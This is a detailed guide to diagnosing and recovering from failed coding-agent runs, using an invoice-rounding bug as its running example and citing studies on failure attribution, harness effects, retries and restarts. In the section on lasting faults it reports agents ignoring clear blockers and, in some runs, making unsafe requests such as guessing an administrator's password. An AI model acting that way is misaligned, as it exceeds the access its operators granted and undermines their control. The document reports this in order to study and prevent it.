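The second step follows a rule from *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a study of failed coding runs. The rule is to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. A step counts as wrong only once the agent has settled on a bad direction, so considering the ledger as a possible cause at step 9 would not have counted as wrong.

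Sometimes the first wrong step is in an earlier attempt. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code the previous one had left. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often on average. Harder requests tended to follow mistakes, which explains part of the gap, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the human developers' code. So if work on invoices fails because of a mistake in an earlier ledger change, the second attempt should start from the version before that change.

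### The records this requires

A log that contains only the final message and the test result isn't enough. Fu and colleagues recommend recording the whole process, and for the invoice procedure the company would need:

- the exact starting version of the code, the installed packages, and the versions and settings of the model and harness
- the input the harness sent with each call, including the context file and any summary that replaced older history
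- each tool call with its arguments, output and running time
- each permission request, the answer, and who or what gave it
- each test result, with the version of the code it applies to
- the final diff and the reason the run ended, such as a final message, a time limit or a crash
- anything a person typed or changed during the run

Teams can easily forget to record the input to each model call. A transcript may show that the developer mentioned a rule at step 2, but not whether compaction had removed it from the input by step 12. The recorded inputs also contain whatever the agent read, including any passwords, so the company should restrict who can open them.

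### Five causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The environment failed | Commands crash or time out, and the unchanged code fails too | Run a fix known to be correct in the same environment |
| The agent lacked context | The decision was reasonable given the agent's input, but contradicts a fact that wasn't in it | Add only that fact |
| A permission rule blocked the work | The agent changes its approach or gives up right after a refusal | Allow that one action in a disposable copy |
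| A test was faulty | The patch does what the brief asks, but the test demands something the brief doesn't mention | Have someone write a correct solution from the brief and test it |
| The model couldn't do the task | It had the facts, nothing blocked it, the tests were fair, and several attempts still failed | Try a stronger model with everything else unchanged |

The fifth diagnosis should come last because it depends on ruling out the other four. One cause can also look like another. For example, if the sandbox stops the tests from writing to a log folder, the agent may give up on testing and submit a patch with an obvious error. The error looks like carelessness by the model, but the blocked write led to it.

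Faulty tasks and tests are common enough to check for early. Wang, Xie and Huo began with 500 candidate runs from public benchmarks and removed 136 of them (27 percent), 88 because the task description was ambiguous and 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description didn't mention. These flaws may not have caused the failure in every run they removed.

Keeping only the runs with exactly one failing test left 102. The agent first went wrong while looking for the relevant code in 42 of these, while writing the patch in 43, during verification in 11, and through a mistake with a tool or command in 6. A failing test at the end of a run therefore often results from a mistake the agent made before it edited anything.

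### How well automated methods find the faulty step

Finding the first wrong step by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failed runs in which teams of agents worked on general tasks such as web research. The labeling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

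Zhang and colleagues then had language models attempt the same job, which researchers call automated failure attribution. The best results were 53.5 percent accuracy for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the exact step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent can take many steps in a run, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure. A workflow with a single coding agent has only one agent to name, so only the 14.2 percent figure is relevant.

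More recent results on code are better. The TrajAudit tool identified the exact step in 52.0 percent of the 102 coding failures, which averaged 52 steps. Earlier methods identified it in 11.8 to 30.4 percent of the same runs. TrajAudit starts from the failing test and hides tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "fail" or "exception", though the model can still open the hidden parts. Without the hints from the failing test, accuracy fell to 34.3 percent.

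These 102 runs are a favorable sample, because Wang and colleagues had removed the vague tasks and unfair tests. The invoice failure wouldn't have qualified, since every test passed. Naming the step also doesn't explain the mistake, since a tool could correctly identify step 12 without detecting that the accounting rule was missing.

People don't fully agree on which step was faulty either, especially in long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between labelers on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They reached 0.91 on customer-service-style runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps.

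Definitions differ too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. In the invoice log, that step would come much later than step 12, because the agent could still have undone its edit when the ledger tests failed. Partly for reasons like these, *CatchBench* (2026) warns against comparing its scores directly with those from other benchmarks.

An automated answer is most useful to a developer as a place to start reading. TrajAudit came within three steps of the correct step in 65.7 percent of cases. In the invoice log, reading the step it picked and the three on either side would mean reading seven steps instead of 31, which would save time. If those seven look fine, the developer can read the rest.

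### Why one rerun proves little

The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Without the accounting rule, an agent that guesses which module is wrong will be right about half the time. If the developer switches to another harness, reruns the task once and gets €3.83, the new harness may not have caused that result.

Cuadron and Gupta measured this variation by having ten models attempt each of 280 chains eight times. On average, the models completed 51 percent of the chains in a single attempt and 71 percent at least once in eight attempts. If every attempt had a 51 percent chance of success, they would be expected to complete 99.7 percent of the chains at least once. So some chains fail almost every time, while others fail only some of the time, and one failed attempt doesn't show which kind of chain it was.

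To test whether the missing rule caused the failure, the developer could run the invoice task ten times with the rule and ten times without it. If all ten runs pass with the rule and only five pass without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. Twenty runs are too many for one small bug, where the developer can add the rule and check the result. They make more sense before a change that will affect every task, such as a new harness.

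For such a change, it is better to run many tasks both ways, starting each pair of runs from the same version. Say the company reruns 40 past tasks, of which 18 pass with the old harness and 26 with the new one. Judged by these totals alone, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Comparing the results task by task might show that 30 tasks came out the same both ways, 9 passed only with the new harness and 1 passed only with the old one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Pairing helps because it keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect of the harness. But if only six tasks had changed, five of them for the better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22 percent of the time.

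Wang and colleagues used this kind of test to compare TrajAudit with earlier methods. Against one of the two strongest, only TrajAudit was right in 29 cases and only the other method was right in 7, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also corrected the faulty step in 30 failed runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded. Some might have succeeded anyway, so measuring how much the corrections contributed would also require resuming the same runs uncorrected.

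### Whether the harness is the weak point

If the harness often causes failures, as Fu and colleagues argue, changing it should change the results. Two studies from 2026 tested this while keeping the model fixed.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands), each with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task. Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, while OpenCode had no turn limit. The table shows how the runs ended, with Qwen's count first and MiniMax's second.

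| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23 / 17 | 25 / 22 | 25 / 21 |
| Reasoning failure, such as stopping when stuck | 20 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 3 / 1 |
| Accepted a wrong solution | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 |
| Ran out of time | 3 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Ran out of turns | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Hung or hit an error | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 8 |

In four of the six combinations, the paper's main results show one or two more solved tasks than are counted here, so small differences mean little. But it is clear that with both models, OpenHands rarely stopped when stuck and instead accepted wrong solutions or ran out of turns.

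Vats and Golev also see a distinct pattern in each of the other two harnesses, with Goose stopping when stuck and OpenCode running out of time. I find this less convincing, because reasoning failures were the most common kind for OpenCode too, and it had no turn limit.

OpenCode and OpenHands each solved 25 tasks with Qwen but failed in different ways. This can happen because the harness influences what the model does when it runs out of good ideas. One harness lets the model stop with a message, while another, such as OpenHands with its built-in retries and verification steps, keeps it working until it submits something plausible or reaches the turn limit. The task remains unsolved either way because neither harness supplies the missing idea. Since a harness can keep a stuck model working, a timeout doesn't prove that the machine was slow.

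Harness choice had little effect on success. For a given model, the differences were 0 to 8 points, and even the largest could be due to chance. The main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio may be too high, because Goose's reported total implies only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is surprisingly few for a harness that resends the history.

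Cuadron and Gupta provide the evidence against the premise. They ran four models with three harnesses (Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi) on 58 of their 280 chains, making one attempt per combination. They compared the results with first attempts by the same models in mini-swe-agent, the minimal harness they used for the rest of the study. A chain counts as complete only if the code passes every hidden test after the twentieth request, so first-attempt success here is much harder than solving one task. The table shows how many of the 58 chains each combination completed.

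| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No harness outperformed mini-swe-agent for any model. The differences ranged from 0 to −29.3 percentage points, and five of the twelve were clearly below zero. When a model failed a chain under both harnesses, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases, which suggests that some requests were hard regardless of the harness.

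But every comparison is with mini-swe-agent, so the study shows that three harnesses failed to beat a good one, not that harnesses are interchangeable. In the last row, GLM-5.3-Flash completed more than twice as many chains with mini-swe-agent as with Codex CLI. Cuadron and Gupta call this a property of the model, which broke existing tests more often with all three other harnesses. A poor match between model and harness seems a better description, since the model broke existing tests in 26 percent of chains with mini-swe-agent and 62 percent with Codex CLI.

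The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because neither found that changing the harness reliably raises success, except in cases such as a small context window that overflows without compaction. The model made a larger difference in the main BOBA experiment, where ten models using the same harness completed between 39 and 67 percent of the chains.

The premise has more support if it includes the checks on the agent's work. In another BOBA experiment, the agent got a message after each failed request that verification had failed, with no other details, and had one chance to repair the code. First-attempt completion rose by 1 to 22 points, and the gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test. Hidden tests triggered the messages, so a company with weaker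 tests should expect a smaller gain.

More specific feedback helped further. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its mistakes in one round when the message named the failing tests, and 16.8 percent when it didn't.

For the invoice failure, the developer should therefore add the missing rule and the two tests first. If several attempts still fail, the developer should try a stronger model next. Switching to a new harness comes last, unless the log shows a specific fault in the current one, such as a summary that dropped an instruction.

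## Deciding whether to continue, restart or stop

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. In the invoice example, the agent never had the accounting rule, so rerunning the same brief would only make it guess again which module was wrong. After a dropped connection, however, the same command may work a few seconds later.

| What the diagnosis shows | Response | Example from the invoice fix |
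|---|---|---|
| A command hit a temporary fault | Repeat the command, up to a limit | The test server drops a connection |
| No definite mistake so far | Continue | The agent is still reading files after five minutes |
| The history is misleading, but the edits look useful | Restart with the edits kept | The new calculation is right, but the agent keeps returning to the ledger |
| The edits follow from a wrong premise | Restart cold | The agent has changed the ledger to match the invoices |
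| The agent lacked a fact, or the task is too hard for the model | Change the brief or the model | Nobody mentioned the accounting rule |
| A lasting fault, a permission rule or a faulty test blocks the work | Hand over to a person | The agent can't write to the invoice module |

Some of these options work better together. A cold restart removes the edits to the ledger, but without a better brief the next agent may make the same edits again.

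### Temporary and lasting faults

A single error message often doesn't show whether a fault is temporary. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the environment in 12 ways to test how agents respond. Some faults were lasting, such as a source folder that only an administrator could change. Two were temporary: a git command that failed once, and a sandbox that rejected two calls and then recovered. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

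When a lasting fault required outside help, agents had enough evidence to recognize it after about 7.5 steps on average. For the locked folder, the evidence was a refused edit plus a sign of the cause, such as the file's owner or a refused attempt to change its permissions. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs used all 80 steps. In 3.9 percent of runs, the agent made an unsafe request, such as guessing the administrator's password. Every unsafe request the study detected under these faults came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

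Giving the agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Unsafe requests made after the evidence was available fell to 0.7 percent of runs. But in 10 of 816 runs with the temporary sandbox fault, the agent gave up too soon, handing over an empty patch after two failed calls when the next call would have worked.

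Agents need a limited number of automatic retries, but the study doesn't establish the best number. It counts a sandbox as lost after three connection errors in a row because the temporary fault used in the study causes two. Chen and colleagues call such thresholds experimental rules.

A rough calculation can help a company choose a retry limit. Suppose that 95 percent of connection errors are temporary and the rest are persistent, and that each retry of a temporary error has an 80 percent chance of working. After one failed retry, the chance that the error is persistent is 21 percent. It rises to 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three, so three retries would be a reasonable limit here. Some other errors, such as a read-only disk, need no retries because the error message already identifies the problem.

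Agents should also space out their retries. If 20 agents lose the test server at the same moment and all retry at once, they may overload it just as it recovers. Jarmak recommends limiting how many requests get through, adding a random delay to each retry, and reserving some capacity for recovery. The billing company's agents could wait about 5, 15 and 45 seconds before successive retries, plus a few random seconds each time.

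When the limit is reached, the agent needs to leave a useful message. A language model graded 3,149 requests for help in the study and rated 74.1 percent of them sufficient for someone to act on. The requests almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent described the agent's own progress incompletely. A good one for the invoice fix might read:

> The test server has refused four connections in a row, so I can't run the full suite. The new tax calculation is in billing/invoice.py, and both new tests pass on this machine. I haven't run the other 1,200 tests since the change. Could you please restart the server? Work can continue when it accepts a connection.

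Some models rarely ask for help even when they have a tool for it. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked in only 19.7 percent of runs with lasting faults. In a separate test on other tasks, Chen and colleagues had the harness remind this model of the errors it had already seen and offer a partly filled-in help request. When the model asked for help, a script removed the fault and let the run continue. The reminder and partly filled-in request raised the share of tasks the model solved from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

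### Why attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts at Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests succeeded less often than independence would predict. The same is true of single tasks.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved over repeated attempts. It solved 27.9 percent at the first attempt, 55.5 percent within seven and 61.1 percent within eleven. If every attempt had an independent 27.9 percent chance of success, the model would have solved about 90 percent within seven (1 − 0.721⁷).

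Differences in task difficulty alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose a model can never solve 44 percent of the tasks and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It will solve 28 percent of all tasks on the first attempt and 55.6 percent within seven, even though no attempt influences another. Real tasks don't fall into two such distinct groups, but the ones left after a failure are harder on average.

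Each later attempt in this experiment started from a clean copy of the repository, but its prompt included the failed patch and part of the test output. To measure the effect of this information, Liufu and colleagues compared informed second attempts with fresh ones that received only the original task. The fresh attempts solved 13.7 percent of the tasks that the first attempts had failed, and the informed ones solved 11.6 percent. Most of the drop from 27.9 percent comes from the difficulty of the remaining tasks, since the success rate fell nearly as far without the added information.

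The gap between 13.7 and 11.6 percent could be chance, and either way it doesn't show that seeing a failure helps. Seeing one did seem to help after the researchers trained the model to recover from failed attempts. The trained model solved 19.0 percent of the remaining tasks with the failure information and 17.0 percent without it. With only the failed patch it solved 15.7 percent, and with only the test output 20.4 percent. This suggests giving the next attempt the test output first and being more careful with the old patch, though the evidence comes from one small model. The feedback also came from the benchmark's own tests, which usually specify a correct fix more fully than a company's existing tests would.

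Repeated attempts bring quickly diminishing returns. By the study's approximate count, the untrained model used about 8.5 million tokens per task solved on first attempts, and about 30 million per additional task solved on attempts two to seven. The eleventh attempt solved 1.4 percent of the tasks still open.

### Whether to abandon an attempt early

Stopping a slow run and starting another saves money only if unpromising runs look different from promising ones early on. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they do, using 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness.

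They asked whether a program could predict the outcome after the first 20,000 tokens. A predictor can appear to do this well just by recognizing hard tasks, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to replace one attempt with another at the same task. They therefore used a measure called within-task AUC, which compares successful and failed runs on the same task:

within-task AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

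Each pair consists of one successful and one failed run on the same task, and pairs from all tasks are counted together. A pair is correctly ordered if the predictor gave the successful run the higher score, and a tie counts as half. For example, a task with two successful and three failed runs has six pairs. If the predictor orders four correctly, ties one and gets one wrong, it scores 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75, on that task. Guessing gives 0.50 on average.

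Simple counts of the agent's actions scored 0.49 to 0.50 at 20,000 tokens. A small language model trained for the purpose scored 0.50 on 32,406 runs. For comparison, the researchers built a predictor based only on how often other attempts at the same task had succeeded. It scored 0.97 on runs pooled across tasks but exactly 0.50 within a task, because it gave every run on that task the same prediction.

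In the largest of the four collections, 87.5 percent of runs had already used a test command by 20,000 tokens, so inactivity alone doesn't explain the lack of a signal. The action counts became slightly informative later, reaching 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23 percent of the runs were still going.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the records to simulate three policies. The first let every attempt continue, the second stopped attempts at 20,000 tokens if their predicted chance of success was low, and the third stopped the same share at random. The simulation replaced each stopped attempt with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two shared a token cap, so with a cap of 75,000, the replacement could use 55,000.

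With that cap, one combination of model and harness solved 28.7 percent of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens when every run continued. Restarting the lowest-scoring half of runs solved 20.7 percent and used slightly more tokens, 69,930. Across different caps and stopping thresholds, continuing was better than restarting in 216 of 224 comparisons, meaning that it did at least as well on both success and token use and strictly better on one. Seven comparisons were ties, and in the remaining one restarting solved very slightly more tasks but used more tokens.

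The figure of 216 slightly overstates the case for continuing, because half of the configurations had caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Those caps left the replacement run 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, and more than 90 percent of runs need more than that. The larger caps are a fairer test, and continuing was better in 111 of those 112 configurations.

Choosing which runs to stop by their predicted chance of success beat stopping them at random by up to 1.98 percentage points. The gain came almost entirely from stopping more runs on hard tasks, which were less likely to succeed anyway. The predictor hardly ever identified the worse attempt at a given task, and in two of the four combinations it did worse than random stopping.

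The simulation covers open-weight models on mostly Python projects, and a better predictor might find something the ones tested missed. The result also doesn't mean a developer should let every run finish. A definite mistake in the agent's plan, such as changing the ledger, is much better evidence for ending a run early than slow progress is.

### Restarting with the edits kept

An attempt that goes wrong may still have produced useful code. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested in August whether a new attempt does better if it can use the edits from the one before. Their system works as follows:

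1. A small monitor reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. From step 20 on, it estimates whether the run will fail.
2. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system waits for the agent's next edit and for five steps without another. This avoids saving half a change.
3. A new run starts with the same model, a clean repository and none of the old conversation.
4. The new agent can inspect the old edits, apply them or ignore them. The system warns it that nobody has verified them.

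Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6 percent of the test tasks without restarts. With the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting with the stopped run's edits available raised this to 71.8 percent. A cold restart after the same alarms reached only 66.8 percent.

The paper's rates explain the difference. The monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs. Of those, 16 would have succeeded and 23 would have failed.

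| Per 100 runs | Edits kept | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost by stopping the run | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Failures turned into successes | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Net change in tasks solved | +5.2 | +0.2 |
| Additional tokens used | 43.8% | 18.2% |

More than half of the advantage over a cold restart comes from the first row, where the monitor had stopped a run that was going well. The new run recovered most of that work from the old edits. An old patch may have been less useful in Liufu and colleagues' experiment because it had already failed the tests, whereas an interrupted patch may be correct.

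The cold restarts also show that outcomes depend strongly on the task. They succeeded on 72.5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded anyway, but on only 20.2 percent of those that would have failed. If luck had decided the first outcome, the two figures would be about the same.

The August and October studies agree that cold restarts gain little or nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the better result in August to keeping the edits, which spares the new run from exploring the repository again. That probably explains part of the difference, but the budgets also differed. In August each restart had a fresh budget, while in October it had only what the first run had left. Neither study tested restarts that kept the edits and shared a budget with the first run, so it isn't clear that they would beat continuing on the same total budget.

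Wang and colleagues also don't test other uses of the 43.8 percent of additional tokens, such as letting every run finish and retrying some of the failures. Their test set had only 100 tasks, with five runs each, so the gain of 5.2 points is less certain than it would be if the 500 runs had been on different tasks.

For the billing company, keeping the edits makes sense if the developer has read them and they follow the accounting rule. The developer should discard any edit to the ledger.

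### Retrying until the tests pass

Many workflows retry automatically until the tests pass. This is risky on hard tasks, because each retry is another chance for a wrong patch to pass.

As before, 95 percent of correct patches and 30 percent of wrong ones pass the tests. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing a correct patch, a patch that passes has only a 26 percent chance of being correct.

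A 10 percent chance of success is realistic when retrying a failed task, since the small model in *FC-SWE* solved 11.6 percent of such tasks on the second attempt.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 tasks of this kind when the workflow accepts the first patch that passes. For simplicity, it assumes that every attempt has the same chances.

| Maximum attempts | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | No patch accepted |
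|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 270 | 635 |
| 3 | 194 | 550 | 256 |
| 10 | 257 | 732 | 11 |

With ten attempts, nearly every task ends with a passing result, but almost three quarters of those results are wrong. A pass after ten attempts is no stronger evidence of a correct result than a pass after one. It may be weaker evidence, because repeated failures suggest that the task is harder than average.

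Feedback from failing tests can make a pass even weaker evidence that a patch is correct. Suppose the agent sees each failing test and, as a result, 50 percent of its wrong patches pass instead of 30 percent. The chance that a passing patch is correct then falls to 17 percent.

A hidden test that the developer runs after the other tests pass helps a great deal. If it rejects 90 percent of the remaining wrong patches and 5 percent of the correct ones, the chance that a surviving patch is correct rises from 26 to 77 percent. The same problem returns if the workflow retries until the hidden test passes too, so a failure of that test should go to the developer before the agent sees it.

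Eleven attempts give wrong patches more chances to pass weak tests than one attempt does, so the rise from 27.9 to 61.1 percent in *FC-SWE* may include some false successes.

### Actions that a retry can repeat

Running the tests twice does no harm, but repeating an action outside the repository can. Suppose the accounts department has approved a script that corrects 340 invoices by subtracting one cent from each total. The connection drops after 200 invoices. If someone runs the script again from the beginning, those 200 totals will be a cent too low.

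A better script recalculates each total from its invoice lines and stores the result. If the old total was €3.84 and the correct one is €3.83, the first run stores €3.83 and so does the second. The script is idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

Even then, repeating a request late can do harm if something has changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent asks a deployment service to deploy version 41 of the billing program. The service does so, but the connection drops before the agent receives the response. Five minutes later a colleague deploys version 42, which contains another fix. If the agent now repeats its request, the service puts version 41 back and removes the colleague's fix.

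The missing answer left the agent unable to tell whether the deployment had happened. Jarmak describes a way to deal with this gap:

1. Before acting, the workflow saves what it is about to do, together with an operation identifier such as "invoice-fix-deployment".
2. It sends the identifier with the request, and the deployment service records it.
3. If the run stops before it can save the result, the next attempt finds the unfinished entry and repeats the request with the same identifier.
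4. The service recognizes the identifier and returns the earlier result without deploying again.

The identifier has to belong to the intended action and stay the same across attempts. If each attempt creates a new one, the service will treat the repeat as a new request. The record also has to be stored outside the session, because a cold restart discards the conversation. Otherwise, the next agent would have no record of an earlier attempt to deploy.

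When a service doesn't accept identifiers, the workflow has to check the current state before repeating the action, for instance by looking at the live version and the deployment history. If the state is still unclear, a person should decide whether to repeat it. This matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing corrected invoices to customers.

Restarting can also create a duplicate if the first attempt is still running. A developer might lose contact with it, assume it has crashed and start another. Jarmak's remedy is to number the successive owners of a task and have the target system reject changes from an old owner. A small company can usually just make sure the first process has stopped.

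She also recommends testing recovery by interrupting a process at different points, including after an action takes effect but before the workflow records it. The billing company could do this with 50 invented invoices by stopping the script after 20, running it again, and checking that all 50 totals are correct.

### A stopping rule for the invoice fix

Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success times the money it would save is greater than its cost. Suppose a developer would take one hour to fix the invoice bug by hand, at a cost of €60. Another attempt costs €2 in tokens and €10 for ten minutes of the developer's time, so it needs more than a 20 percent chance (12 ÷ 60) of producing a correct fix.

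The developer can only guess that chance, but the guess should fall after each failure unless something changes. The table shows how this might work after the first attempt changed the ledger. Each estimate assumes the earlier attempts failed.

| Next step | What is different | Estimated chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same brief again | Nothing | 10% | Don't |
| Second attempt | The brief has the accounting rule and both tests, and the ledger edits are gone | 80% | Go ahead |
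| Third attempt | The agent gets the test output and any edits that the developer has checked | 25% | Go ahead |
| Fourth attempt | A stronger model | 30% | Go ahead |
| Fifth attempt | Nothing new | 5% | Fix the bug by hand |

With these estimates, about one task in ten would still be unsolved after the fourth attempt (0.20 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 10.5 percent). The company could turn the table into a rule that anyone can follow:

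- Repeat a command after a connection error at most three times. If the command changes anything outside the repository, check first whether it has already taken effect.
- Let an attempt finish unless its plan or edits contradict the brief, it meets a lasting fault, or it reaches 40 minutes, twice the usual time.
- After a failure, find the cause before starting again. Don't start another attempt unless the brief, the evidence or the model has changed.
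- When the visible tests pass, run the hidden one. If it fails, stop and look at the patch.
- After four attempts in all, have a developer fix the bug by hand.

The developer should stop early if the remaining obstacle is a decision that only a person can make. For example, if an attempt fails because nobody knows whether to round tax once per invoice or once per tax rate, the developer should ask the accounts department, even if the agent has three attempts left.
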